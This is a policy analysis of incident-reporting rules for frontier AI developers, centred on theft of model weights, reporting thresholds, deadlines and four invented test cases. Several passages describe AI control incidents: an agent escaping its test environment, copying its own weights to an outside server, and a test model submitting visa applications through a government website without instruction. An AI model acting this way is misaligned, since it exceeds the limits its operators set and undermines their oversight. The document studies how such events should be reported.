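The distillation campaigns against Claude fit both bills even less well than the Mythos case does, because the developer itself gave each false account access. New York's June 2025 wording, later abandoned, would have been a better starting point for these cases than anything in either federal text.

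### When the AI system is the source

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) also has no harm condition, but it covers a different kind of event. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents.

The document defines an "SI control incident" (SI, or "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI) as an occurrence in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits set by its operator, including unwritten ones. The actions "may or may not affect an external party", so an agent that escapes its test environment without doing damage has still caused an incident. A near miss falls short of an incident but presents "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Unlike Moran's clause, the near-miss definition includes cases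 in which the company's own safeguards prevented the incident.

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. If an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in a web page (prompt injection), the agencies treat the action as instructed. They explain the division by contrasting the new definition with the federal definition of cybersecurity incidents in 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(2). The federal definition depends mainly on what an event puts at risk, whereas a control incident has to start with an AI system. An event can meet both definitions, for example when an agent breaks into another company's computers without instructions.

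An outsider's theft of weights is therefore not a control incident, even if the thief uses the developer's own agent. An intruder's use of a hosted model to attack someone else is not one either, because the model is following the intruder's instructions. But an agent that copied its own weights to an outside server without instructions would clearly qualify. The agencies advise developers to watch the channels through which an agent could make such copies or run a model unmonitored.

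For these outside attacks, the practices rely on existing reporting duties. According to the National Law Review's summary, companies should first meet their legal obligations, including cybersecurity reports to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. A private developer may have few legal obligations to report, because CISA's rule for critical infrastructure isn't in force, the SEC's test concerns investors, and the defence clause applies only to certain contractors. The agencies have assigned the theft of weights to a cyber reporting system that still imposes no general federal duty on AI developers.

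A developer may also be unable to tell at first which kind of incident has occurred. If an agent with access to the weight store sends a very large file to an unknown server, it may have decided to make a backup, or it may have followed a command that a spy planted in a document. The network records would look the same in both cases. Under either bill, the developer would report the transfer and could explain the cause later. Under the October practices, the cause determines whether the event belongs to the voluntary scheme, so a company that waited to establish the cause could delay its report by weeks.

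The practices' advice on evidence may help more in cases of weight theft. They call for time-stamped, tamper-evident logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did, and for records of the actions that controls blocked. According to a summary by lawyers in the National Law Review, companies should also notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that weren't its final target. The lawyers expect the voluntary practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. They also warn that keeping so many records may conflict with privacy and data-deletion rules, a conflict companies should resolve before an incident.

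### An incident as a failed claim

In the academic paper *A Proposal for an Incident Regime That Tracks and Counters Threats to National Security Posed by AI Systems* (2025), Ortega suggests that a developer should have to write a "national security case" before it deploys a frontier model. The case would make specific claims to support the argument that the model won't endanger national security. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours.

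If the case includes the claim that only named employees can open the weight store, the theft of the engineer's login immediately weakens that claim, because for an hour the thief could open it too. The theft must be reported whether or not he did, so the definition works as a potential-access trigger here. The definition can also cover unauthorised use. If a developer has claimed that only 40 vetted companies can query a model, a stranger's query shows that the claim is false, even though the stranger never accesses the weights.

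The definition is broader than OMB's in one respect. Under federal policy, a serious software flaw isn't a breach until somebody exploits it or the agency loses control of the data. Under this definition, discovering a flaw is arguably an event, and it can weaken a claim that the weights are secure. A strict reading would therefore require a 24-hour notice for every serious flaw in the software that protects the stored weights. To avoid this, a developer would need to write its claims with some tolerance, for instance by saying that it repairs serious flaws within a set number of days.

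That freedom in drafting is also the proposal's main weakness. Describing defences precisely gives a developer more to report, so it could limit its duties by claiming little. The government would have to set minimum claims or review each case before accepting it. Because developers would submit the case at deployment, theft of a model still in training would also need a separate rule, and a developer's most capable model may spend months in training.

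### The White House reporting system

The administration has asked for earlier reports but has not yet defined what companies must report. In September, Axios' *Scoop* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House's framework for advanced AI had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. On 4 October, President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

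*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. Counted from that date, the period ends on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the defence department, is to build the reporting system, which should give the government early warnings of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues.

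A list like this could include both weight theft and unauthorised use. It could also include far more incidents, because a jailbreak is any trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, and an ordinary paying customer can attempt one from a valid account. Without a threshold, a developer would have to report many trivial jailbreaks as well as the theft of its best model. The published description doesn't specify how certain a developer must be, or when a deadline would start.

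Even so, the task force's leaders have told companies that they won't tolerate "delayed notification". They also called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Axios through Anadolu Agency. The article reports no mechanism for monitoring compliance and no stated penalty. The warning is also hard to obey because nobody has said what counts as late.

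The warning came after Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. Drawing on Bloomberg's report of a White House account, Stan notes that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Making reporting mandatory would probably require an act of Congress.

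### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which changed the prospects of all these bills. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925*, listed the act in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

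Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays Politico's report that the new version would expand incident reporting, and that she may advance it without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. She released a summary on 19 November, but the text was still not out a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Until the text is released, it is unclear whether "expand" means covering more kinds of incident, lowering the standard of proof or requiring longer reports.

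The two versions also treat state laws differently, which affects how early American developers could be required to report. The July bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for incident reporting. The July bill's *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Those states' injury condition would no longer apply to developers, but no state could require them to report a stolen login either. Trahan's November version would override only weaker state laws, so a state could add a potential-access trigger to the federal one.

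Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act faces the same January deadline. He co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, and its members plan to help write AI bills, according to Lau and colleagues. He and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The bill is before the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants the House to pass it before the new Congress begins.

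Lieu's bill is poorly suited to weight theft. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers a system only if a company offers it to others and it earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill would not cover the theft of a model that its developer had never released. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, which probably include the breach of Hugging Face that came to light two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill.

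Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell has published a framework that would require prompt reports of material safety and security incidents, including failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. The framework is an outline for legislation and doesn't yet include the wording that would determine when a report is required. Until amendments in September 2025, Scott Wiener's California bill covered thefts of model weights that injured no one. Wiener has since won a seat in the House and will be able to propose a federal version from January.

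## The costs of reporting too early and too late

A developer that reports every suspicion will send the authorities many false alarms, but one that waits for proof may not report the theft of a model until after the thief has used it. Existing rules balance these errors differently, usually without estimating how large either one is.

### When a report is worth its cost

Suppose a developer sees signs of a breach and has to decide whether to report before it knows more. Let p be the probability that the breach is real, B the loss that early notice would avoid, and C the full cost of the report to the developer and the authority. The report costs C whether or not the breach is real. It avoids the loss B only if the breach is real, so on average it avoids p × B. The report is worth making when

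p × B > C

or, equivalently, when p is higher than C ÷ B, the break-even probability.

Suppose, using invented figures, that C is $50,000. This is far more than the $600 of staff time that the bank regulators estimated for a notice, because it also includes lawyers' fees, the authority's work, and the risk of a leak or lawsuit. If a thief may have copied a dangerous model and early notice would avoid $100 million in damage, the break-even probability is 0.05%, so the developer should report even if the chance of theft is only 1 in 2,000. If a thief may have stolen a customer's password and early notice would avoid only $200,000 in losses, the break-even probability is 25%, so the developer should usually investigate first.

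B includes only the damage that notice can prevent. Suppose a thief could use the model to cause $5 billion in damage, and a warning makes it two percentage points more likely that someone stops him. B is then $100 million. If the authority has no staff to act on the warning, B is close to zero.

A developer that considers only its own costs will set a higher threshold, because early notice mostly protects other people. If it pays $40,000 of the cost and notice would save it $400,000 in losses, its break-even probability is 10%, which is 200 times society's. Without a legal duty, it has little reason to report a 5% chance that someone has stolen its model.

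### One real breach in a thousand alerts

When a security team first sees an alert, p is usually small. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one alert in 1,000 is a real breach, and that a quick check flags 90% of real breaches and 2% of other alerts. Out of 1,000 alerts, the check flags an average of 0.9 real breaches and about 20 false alarms, so the chance that a flagged alert is real is 0.9 ÷ 20.9, or about 4.3%. The check is fairly accurate, but most of the alerts it flags are false because so few alerts are real breaches.

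The table uses 10,000 alerts, ten of them real, to avoid fractions. It adds a second check that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are independent of the first's. An alert flagged by both checks has about a 67% chance of being real. Laws don't attach percentages to terms such as "reasonable belief", so matching the checks to the legal standards is a matter of interpretation.

| Standard of proof | Which alerts the developer reports | Number of reports | Real breaches among them |
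|---|---|---|---|
| Any possibility | All of them | 10,000 | 10 |
| Reasonable possibility | Those the first check flags | About 209 | 9 |
| Reasonable belief | Those both checks flag | About 12 | About 8 |
| Confirmation | Those an investigation proves | At most 9, if it investigates only flagged alerts | All of them |

For the dangerous model, a 4.3% chance is 86 times the break-even probability. Nobody can estimate B precisely for a stolen model, but reporting a flagged alert would be worthwhile even if early notice avoided only $1.2 million instead of $100 million. For the customer's password, 4.3% is well below the 25% threshold, so the developer should wait for the second check.

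Requiring reasonable belief instead of a reasonable possibility would avoid about 197 reports and save nearly $10 million, but it would also leave about one more real breach unreported. The stricter standard would be worthwhile if early notice of that breach were worth $200,000, but not if it were worth $100 million.

The calculation treats B as fixed, but too many reports would reduce it. With B fixed, reporting all 10,000 alerts about the dangerous model seems justified, since even an unchecked alert has a 0.1% chance of being real. But if the authority could follow up only 500 of them, chosen at random, each real breach would have only a 5% chance of being looked into. The average value of a report on a real breach would fall from $100 million to $5 million, and the break-even probability would rise to 1%, so reporting every alert would no longer be worthwhile. If only the 209 flagged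 alerts were reported, the authority could follow up all of them.

### What starts the clock

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of financial authorities, compared reporting rules across countries in its *Recommendations to Achieve Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). Deadlines ran from an incident's occurrence, from its detection, or from the point at which its effects became serious enough to require a report. In the Board's 2022 survey, very few authorities counted from occurrence, and the rest were evenly split between the other two. Most allowed 24 hours or less for a first report.

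American rules also differ in how much a company must know before the reporting clock starts. Suppose an alert about the store of model weights goes off on day 1. A first check flags it on day 2, a second check flags it on day 6, and investigators prove on day 40 that a thief opened the store. The table compares only the clocks and leaves out each rule's other conditions, such as California's requirement of an injury.

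| What starts the clock | Example | When it starts here | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | China's Cybersecurity Law, as the Board classifies it | When the thief got in, perhaps before day 1 | Nothing, though the deadline may pass before the company knows |
| A reasonable possibility during an investigation | The Department of Homeland Security's 2023 model definition | Arguably day 2 | Failing to investigate |
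| Discovery | California's SB 53 | Day 2, 6 or 40, depending on what "discovering" means | Leaving alerts unread, or disputing the word |
| Reasonable belief | The FRONTIER Act | Probably day 6 | Failing to gather facts |
| Determination | The bank regulators' 2021 rule | Day 40 or later | Postponing the conclusion |

A report becomes less valuable as the thief gets more time to copy, sell or use the model. Suppose it loses half its remaining value every ten days. Waiting from day 2 to day 6 for the second check then loses about 24% of B. With a 4.3% chance of a real breach, the average loss is about $1 million for the dangerous model and about $2,100 for the customer's password. Waiting can save at most $50,000, the cost of an unnecessary report, so it makes sense for the password but not for the model.

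When a breach takes weeks to confirm, a short reporting deadline doesn't make up for starting the clock at confirmation. The Financial Stability Board reasons that a rule can set a shorter deadline if the clock starts when an incident reaches a threshold of seriousness, because the company has already done much of the assessment by then. This is reasonable for an outage, where the effects may be obvious within hours. But if a theft takes 40 days to prove, a 36-hour deadline instead of a 72-hour one shortens the total delay by less than 4%.

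A reporting period that starts early can also be very short. According to the Financial Stability Board, Regulation SCI, the SEC's rule for exchanges and other market infrastructure, requires notice immediately once responsible staff have "a reasonable basis to conclude" that a reportable event has occurred. A written notice is due within 24 hours. The first notice can be immediate because the fuller account comes later.

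### How a late clock can reward poor records

Suppose two developers suffer the same intrusion under a rule that gives them 72 hours from confirmed access to report it. One keeps complete logs and employs a large investigation team. It confirms the access on day 5 and must report by day 8. The other deletes its logs after a week and assigns one analyst, who finds that the entries she needs are gone. She can't confirm the access, so her company never has to report. The developer that spent more on security therefore faces questions from the authorities that the other avoids.

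Starting the clock at detection reduces this problem but creates a similar one, because a company can avoid detecting anything by leaving its alerts unread. The Financial Stability Board notes that a clock starting at occurrence might encourage companies to invest in detection. But even a company with excellent monitoring would then report late if a skilled intruder stayed hidden past the deadline. A presumption of access deals more directly with missing logs, and a test of what the company should have known deals with unread alerts.

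The evidence that companies respond to these incentives is indirect. Companies exploited the encryption exemptions that Kesari studied. Wei and Heim describe a similar case involving American car makers, whose duty to hand over documents about safety defects was unclear. The car makers denied that defects existed, gave regulators confusing answers and disputed that the problems affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems. Both cases show companies exploiting the wording of a duty, which makes it plausible that some would exploit a deadline that starts only once a breach is proven. Neither case measures whether companies investigate more slowly under such a deadline.

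Companies and their lobbyists think it matters when the reporting clock starts. Two financial associations, for example, asked the FTC to start it when a company determines that a breach has occurred. A company may prefer this because it wants to avoid reporting something false, so the preference doesn't prove bad faith. The Financial Stability Board lists fear of reputational damage and closer supervision among the possible causes of late reports, along with poor detection, unclear rules and staff who don't trust their managers. It also suggests that companies given a fixed deadline will tend to report near the end of it. The Board offers these as explanations, without measurements.

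Regulators could test the effect of clocks that start late by requiring each report to give the dates of the first alert and of the company's conclusion. If companies under a determination clock consistently took longer to reach similar conclusions than companies under a discovery clock, the incentive to delay would be a likely cause. This comparison would still miss incidents that companies never confirmed. The Financial Stability Board proposes inspections that compare a company's internal incident log with the incidents it reported, which could reveal those cases if the company keeps its log honestly.

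### Reporting while the investigation continues

Congress created the Cyber Incident Reporting Council in CIRCIA, a 2022 law on critical infrastructure, to find ways to align federal reporting rules. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published the council's findings in September 2023. Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) counts 45 federal reporting requirements at 22 agencies in the DHS report. The DHS report proposed a model definition for all of the agencies to use.

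Under the model definition, an incident is reportable if it leads to, or could reasonably lead to, any of four effects. The law firm Wiley summarises them in *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023):

- a substantial loss of a network's confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a disruption of the company's operations, or a significant adverse effect on them
- disclosure of, or unauthorised access to, the personal information of a significant number of people
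- a potential disruption of other critical infrastructure

A company can't avoid reporting by keeping its investigation open, because incidents still under investigation are reportable, as Skadden explains. Under the model, companies have 72 hours to report once they reasonably believe that a reportable incident has occurred, even if they don't yet know how serious it is.

This distinction suits the engineer's stolen login. The developer knows that someone stole the login, and while it investigates, the theft could reasonably lead to a substantial loss of confidentiality. The gaps in the logs would be a reason to report. The model suits an unexplained alert less well because the developer may not yet believe that any incident has occurred, which is why the model's clock only "arguably" starts on day 2 in the earlier example.

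In its 2024 proposal for the CIRCIA rule, CISA followed the model definition where it could, but didn't adopt the part about possible effects. It accepted that both approaches have good policy reasons behind them, but read Congress's phrase "require the occurrence of" as limiting reports to incidents with actual effects. CISA said, for example, that a company typically wouldn't have to report missing credentials if it disabled them before anyone used them to enter the system.

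The stolen login resembles this example, except that nobody knows whether the thief used it. CISA also wrote that even brief access to privileged credentials, or to a machine that controls logins across a network, could be a substantial loss of confidentiality. An official could apply this second example to a stolen login that gives access to a frontier model's stored weights. The developer could reply that the example concerns an intruder who has reached credentials inside a system, not a password stolen outside it. Whether the theft is reportable could therefore depend on which of CISA's examples it resembles more.

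The Financial Stability Board addressed a related problem in 2023. If a company must report only once an incident becomes serious, the authority hears about it only after the damage has reached that level. The Board advises that companies "need not wait for absolute certainty" and that authorities should encourage them to report when they can see that an incident will probably cross the reporting threshold. One way to do this, it says, is to include clauses covering incidents "likely to" cross the threshold. The drawback is that companies must predict how an incident will develop as well as assess its effects so far.

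According to the Financial Stability Board, banks supervised by the European Central Bank must report an incident within two hours of when it exceeds the reporting thresholds, or of when they can reasonably assume that it will, whichever is earlier. Australia's financial regulator requires reports of incidents that had the potential to affect a company or its customers materially. Hong Kong's regulator expects banks to report suspected attacks that may leak sensitive data.

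A "likely" threshold can still be too demanding for a dangerous model. If it means more likely than not, an alert with a 4.3% chance of being real doesn't qualify, even though the benefits of reporting it may far outweigh the drawbacks. The Financial Stability Board's *Achieving Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), which summarises responses to its consultation, states that the advice on early reporting excludes near misses. A clause based on that advice would probably cover an intruder found near the weights when copying seemed imminent, but not a stolen login that the developer had already cancelled. The DHS wording, "could reasonably lead to", suits stolen weights better because it covers a theft that is unlikely but would be very harmful.

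### How many reports arrive, and how many don't

The strongest evidence for the worry about overload comes from other fields, where harmless incidents are common. In a hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If a similar ratio applied to AI, a duty to report every near miss could produce hundreds of reports for each harmful event. Hospital errors differ from deliberate attacks, however, so the ratio suggests a risk in broad definitions but does not predict how many AI incidents would be reported.

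The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad definitions could hide important reports, and that vague ones lead companies to report inconsistently. The false-alarm calculation supports the first concern, since reporting every unchecked alert could overwhelm an authority. But a rule could be narrower without requiring harm or proof. It could apply only to the weight stores of the most dangerous models and require a quick check before a report, while still covering cases in which access is uncertain.

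The number of reports also depends on how many companies must file them. By an estimate that Mondaq reports, one extra false alarm from each entity under CISA's proposed rule would add 316,000 reports a year. If five frontier developers each had 10,000 alerts a year about their weight stores and reported those that the first check flagged, the authority would receive about 1,045 reports, or roughly four each working day. A small office could handle that many, but it would have to identify the 45 real breaches among them.

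A reporting system can receive many reports and still be useful. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and other aviation staff report hazards to NASA, has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. That is about 40,000 a year. NASA has regularly identified hazards from these reports and found information that wasn't available elsewhere. But NASA doesn't need to respond to each report within hours, while an office that receives reports of weight theft might.

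Reports are also more informative when they can be compared. According to MeriTalk, on 9 November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed form that uses standard terms for attackers' methods, which helps it connect incidents that look unrelated. If three developers reported the same unusual sign-in within a week, each sign-in would be more likely to be part of a real attack than it seemed on its own. A developer that waited for proof before reporting would deprive the others of that evidence.

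Under-reporting is harder to measure because nobody sees the missing reports, though researchers can sometimes estimate it for events that leave physical evidence. The longer version of Wei and Heim's paper cites a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. Theft of model weights may leave no visible damage, so its reporting rate could be much lower.

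Voluntary reporting doesn't reliably fill the gap. American railways adopted a confidential reporting system modelled on aviation's and also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim. They cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's MedWatch database because the law requires them to. The voluntary sharing of near misses that the Frontier Model Forum prefers would also depend on developers choosing to take part. The Forum's members have agreed to share safety information, but Wei and Heim note that competition between AI developers may discourage this.

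Some evidence also suggests that mandatory reporting reduces harm. According to Wei and Heim, Kesari found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. The reports may have deterred careless security more than they helped officials respond to particular breaches. If so, B in the decision rule understates the benefit of a reporting duty, because it includes only the loss that one early notice avoids.

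### Legal risk, leaks and distraction

Companies often give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting. An early report is especially risky because it may turn out to be wrong, or may record doubts that a plaintiff's lawyer later quotes. In the earlier example, if reporting also exposed the developer to an average of $60,000 in legal costs, its cost of reporting would rise from $40,000 to $100,000, and its own break-even probability from 10% to 25%.

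Protecting reports from legal use removes much of this extra cost. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, though the survey didn't measure whether they actually reported more. Aviation's system removes names from reports and, with some exceptions, stops the regulator from using them for enforcement. The AI Incident Reporting Act would likewise limit how governments and courts use a developer's report.

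If such limits cover the underlying evidence as well as the report, a careless developer could report a breach to shield itself from punishment. Protection that covers only the report avoids this. Financial companies wanted broader protection, according to the Financial Stability Board. They asked for assurances that sharing information about incidents wouldn't lead to legal proceedings, penalties or closer supervision. The Board encouraged authorities to use shared information constructively rather than punitively, but didn't recommend a general immunity.

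Leaks are a more serious objection to early reporting, because a report may describe a weakness that the developer hasn't yet repaired. Even regulators can be breached, as the intrusion into the OCC's email showed. The Financial Stability Board found that financial companies most often reported cyber incidents by unencrypted email. It recommends secure channels, protected storage and a backup channel. DHS also asked Congress to exempt incident reports from the Freedom of Information Act, according to Wiley.

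A developer can further protect confidentiality by leaving technical details out of its first report. An authority can start looking for a stolen model if it knows which model may be missing, when the theft may have happened and whom to call. Investigators can collect a map of the weight store or a description of the flaw later, in person or through a secure system. The first report still needs to include enough information for the authority to judge which reports are urgent.

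Reporting also takes time from the people dealing with the breach. The Financial Stability Board set out the reporting duties of one large international bank whose incident had to be reported everywhere it operated. In the first 72 hours, the bank would have to call at least five authorities, send 7 to 13 written reports, complete 12 to 14 initial forms and enter details in 5 to 9 online portals. Its incident responders would have to check each report for accuracy as the facts changed. NYU's *Lessons from The Financial Stability Board's Report on Cyber Incident Reporting* argues that requiring too much attention to reporting takes scarce security staff away from protecting systems.

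Most of the bank's burden comes from the number of authorities and forms. A later trigger would postpone that work but not reduce it, so a single recipient and a shared form would help more. Timing still matters because responders are busiest in the first three days. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis will produce unreliable reports or unrealistic workloads. The Financial Stability Board therefore recommends an initial report with whatever the company knows, such as when it detected the incident, possible causes, immediate effects and a contact person. The company then provides updates and a final analysis.

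A company that reports early also needs a way to correct a mistake. After its consultation, the Financial Stability Board added advice that companies should be able to "downgrade" an incident by telling the authority they no longer think it meets the threshold. If most early reports are false alarms, most will end this way, so withdrawing one should be quick and carry no penalty. In cases of suspected theft of model weights, the authority should still ask what evidence ruled out the theft, such as a complete record of outbound traffic, because a developer that has merely stopped looking can't be confident that nothing was taken.

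## Applying the triggers to four cases

A reporting trigger that looks sensible in a statute can still miss the events its drafters had in mind. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps by applying eight criteria to ten AI incidents. Most of the group belong to an AI governance taskforce at Arcadia Impact. They found that laws requiring proof of harm can miss incidents that need a quick response. None of the ten incidents was a theft of model weights, so testing the triggers on weight theft requires invented cases.

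### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues designed their criteria to decide when an incident needs an international response. An assessor works through these questions in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Did the incident involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the exfiltration of weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, the assessor escalates it at once, whether or not harm has followed.
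4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor considers them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Would containing it take cooperation between countries?
7. Did permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The assessors escalated five of the ten incidents, chose a more limited alert for two, and discarded three. One of the escalated cases involved hackers linked to China who used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage. The assessors discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

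In the incident closest to a stolen login, Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed. Security researchers got in within three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens that software uses to sign in. The resulting harm was minor, but an attacker with the same tokens could have done severe damage. The case triggered an alert under the near-miss question.

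Some incidents became serious only when the assessors considered them together. At its peak, the image generator of the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented. A single image scored low on the severity scale, but the assessors escalated the series as a whole. This result needs some caution, because Gomez and colleagues write that the case didn't reach the required severity level in any single category of harm, so the assessors had to rely on their own judgement to escalate it. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently, and that ten incidents can't represent every kind of risk.

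The group's finding about harm concerns events that a developer can see but whose results it can't, such as the theft of model weights. Gomez and colleagues argue that a rule should require action before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is highly probable unless someone acts, and when no single organisation can see both the danger and its result.

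Stolen weights clearly meet the visibility condition, and time is usually short because a thief can pass the file on within hours. The requirement that harm be highly probable fits less well. Early notice can be worthwhile even when the chance of a theft is only a few per cent, if the possible damage is large enough, so a strict reading of this requirement would exclude many cases where a report makes sense.

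Their main precedent has a similar limit. The World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. The country doesn't have to wait for widespread harm, but there must be a case to report. A stolen login with gaps in the logs is more like an unlocked laboratory freezer, because it shows that someone could have gained access but not that any harm followed.

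For developers' reports, California's clause on weights mentions only death or bodily injury, according to the definition reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack. Gomez and colleagues describe the clause as covering "death, bodily injury, or property damage", but the section number they cite belongs to a chapter of the state's Labor Code on employees' reports, also according to Counsel Stack. The law is therefore further from their recommendation than they suggest.

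### Four cases and seven rules

Each of these invented cases involves a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and is good at finding flaws in software.

**A. The nine-day login.** Criminals steal an engineer's login, which can read the stored weights for nine days before the security team notices and cancels it. The logs for six of those days are missing, and the rest show nothing unusual.

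**B. The copy outside.** A security company finds a file on a rented server abroad. The developer compares the file with its model's weights and confirms that it is a full copy. Nobody knows who put it there, and there is no sign that anyone has run it.

**C. The contractor's account.** The developer offers the model to only 40 companies because of the model's hacking ability. Five outsiders use a contractor's account to query it for two weeks, apparently for harmless programming. They never see the weights.

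**D. False accounts.** A rival opens 20,000 accounts under false names on the developer's public service and collects three million answers to train its own model.

The table assumes that each rule applies to the developer, that the developer has signed the EU Code, and that both House bills are law and cover the model. It substitutes "model weights" for "personally identifiable information" in M-17-12 and for "customer information" in the FTC's rule, and drops the FTC's minimum of 500 consumers. Deadlines run from when the developer learns the facts above, unless otherwise noted.

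| Rule | A. Nine-day login | B. Copy outside | C. Contractor's account | D. False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-17-12 with "model weights" | Yes, without unreasonable delay | Yes, without unreasonable delay | Probably not | No |
| Bank regulators' 36-hour rule | No | Probably not | No | No |
| FTC-style presumption | Probably, within 30 days | Yes, within 30 days | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No, unless death or injury follows | No, unless death or injury follows | No | No |
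| EU Code | Arguably, within 5 days | Yes, within 5 days | Arguably, within 5 days | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | Only if other facts suggest that the thief signed in, then within 72 hours | Yes, within 72 hours | Probably not | Probably not |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, within 7 days | Yes, within 7 days | Perhaps | Probably not |

Five of the seven rules would require a report on the copy outside, but only SB 53 and the Code apply to AI developers as such today. Under these rules, a developer that hasn't signed the Code would have no clear duty to report any of the four cases.

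### Where the wording decides

The nine-day login produces the most disagreement. Under an FTC-style presumption, the developer's duty to report depends on whether having a working login counts as access, as the FTC's explanation suggests, or whether someone has to use it. Encryption probably wouldn't remove that duty. Someone using a login with read access to the weights normally gets them decrypted, so the thief wouldn't need to steal the key separately.

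The EU Code's glossary, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines "exfiltration" more broadly than the word suggests, as "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by the model or an unauthorised actor. Proof that the thief accessed the weights would therefore be enough, without proof of copying. But the glossary doesn't mention potential access, and the developer could say it knows only of a stolen password.

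Under the FRONTIER Act, whether there is a reasonable belief in access depends largely on why the logs are missing. If the company deletes logs after three days to save money, their absence is no evidence about the thief. If someone erased the logs for exactly those six days, the erasure suggests that an intruder was inside, and a reasonable belief in access would be hard to deny.

The AI Incident Reporting Act applies more easily to this case than to a login that the security team cancels within an hour. Its near-miss clause covers a theft that was reasonably likely but was prevented by something other than the developer's safeguards. If nothing was stolen despite nine days without a response, the developer can hardly credit its safeguards. For the clause to apply, the developer would still have to judge that a theft had been reasonably likely.

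Even with the copy outside the developer's systems, the incident probably wouldn't meet the bank rule's disruption test, and the developer might dispute that it had suffered harm. Reed Smith's *Banking and financial* (2022) notes that the rule doesn't define "actual harm", although it gives examples such as ransomware and attacks that flood a service with traffic. Silent copying resembles neither, but the loss of confidentiality should still count because the rule's definition of an incident includes it.

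The Code requires a report if the "involvement" of a developer's model led to a serious cybersecurity breach. This probably covers a human thief taking the weights, because the glossary expressly includes exfiltration by an unauthorised actor. A developer could argue that the model was only the thing stolen and did nothing to cause the breach.

The case of the contractor's account is hard to classify under any rule that depends on weights. OMB's examples of a breach include a malicious actor accessing a computer system that holds personal information. If a legislature adapted that example along with the definition, an official could argue that the outsiders had entered a system that held weights. But the outsiders could only send questions to the model, and the definition would still require actual or potential access to the protected information.

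Under the Code, the outsiders' entry could be a cybersecurity breach, though perhaps not a serious one. *EU AI Act*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered, so developers have some leeway.

The AI Incident Reporting Act might cover the contractor's account in another way, through its requirement to update earlier reports. The U.S. House of Representatives text makes a dangerous hacking capability reportable in itself, so the developer should already have reported the model. The bill requires updates when "additional material information" about a reported matter becomes available. Five strangers' use of the model is arguably material to a report on its hacking ability, even if they did nothing harmful with it.

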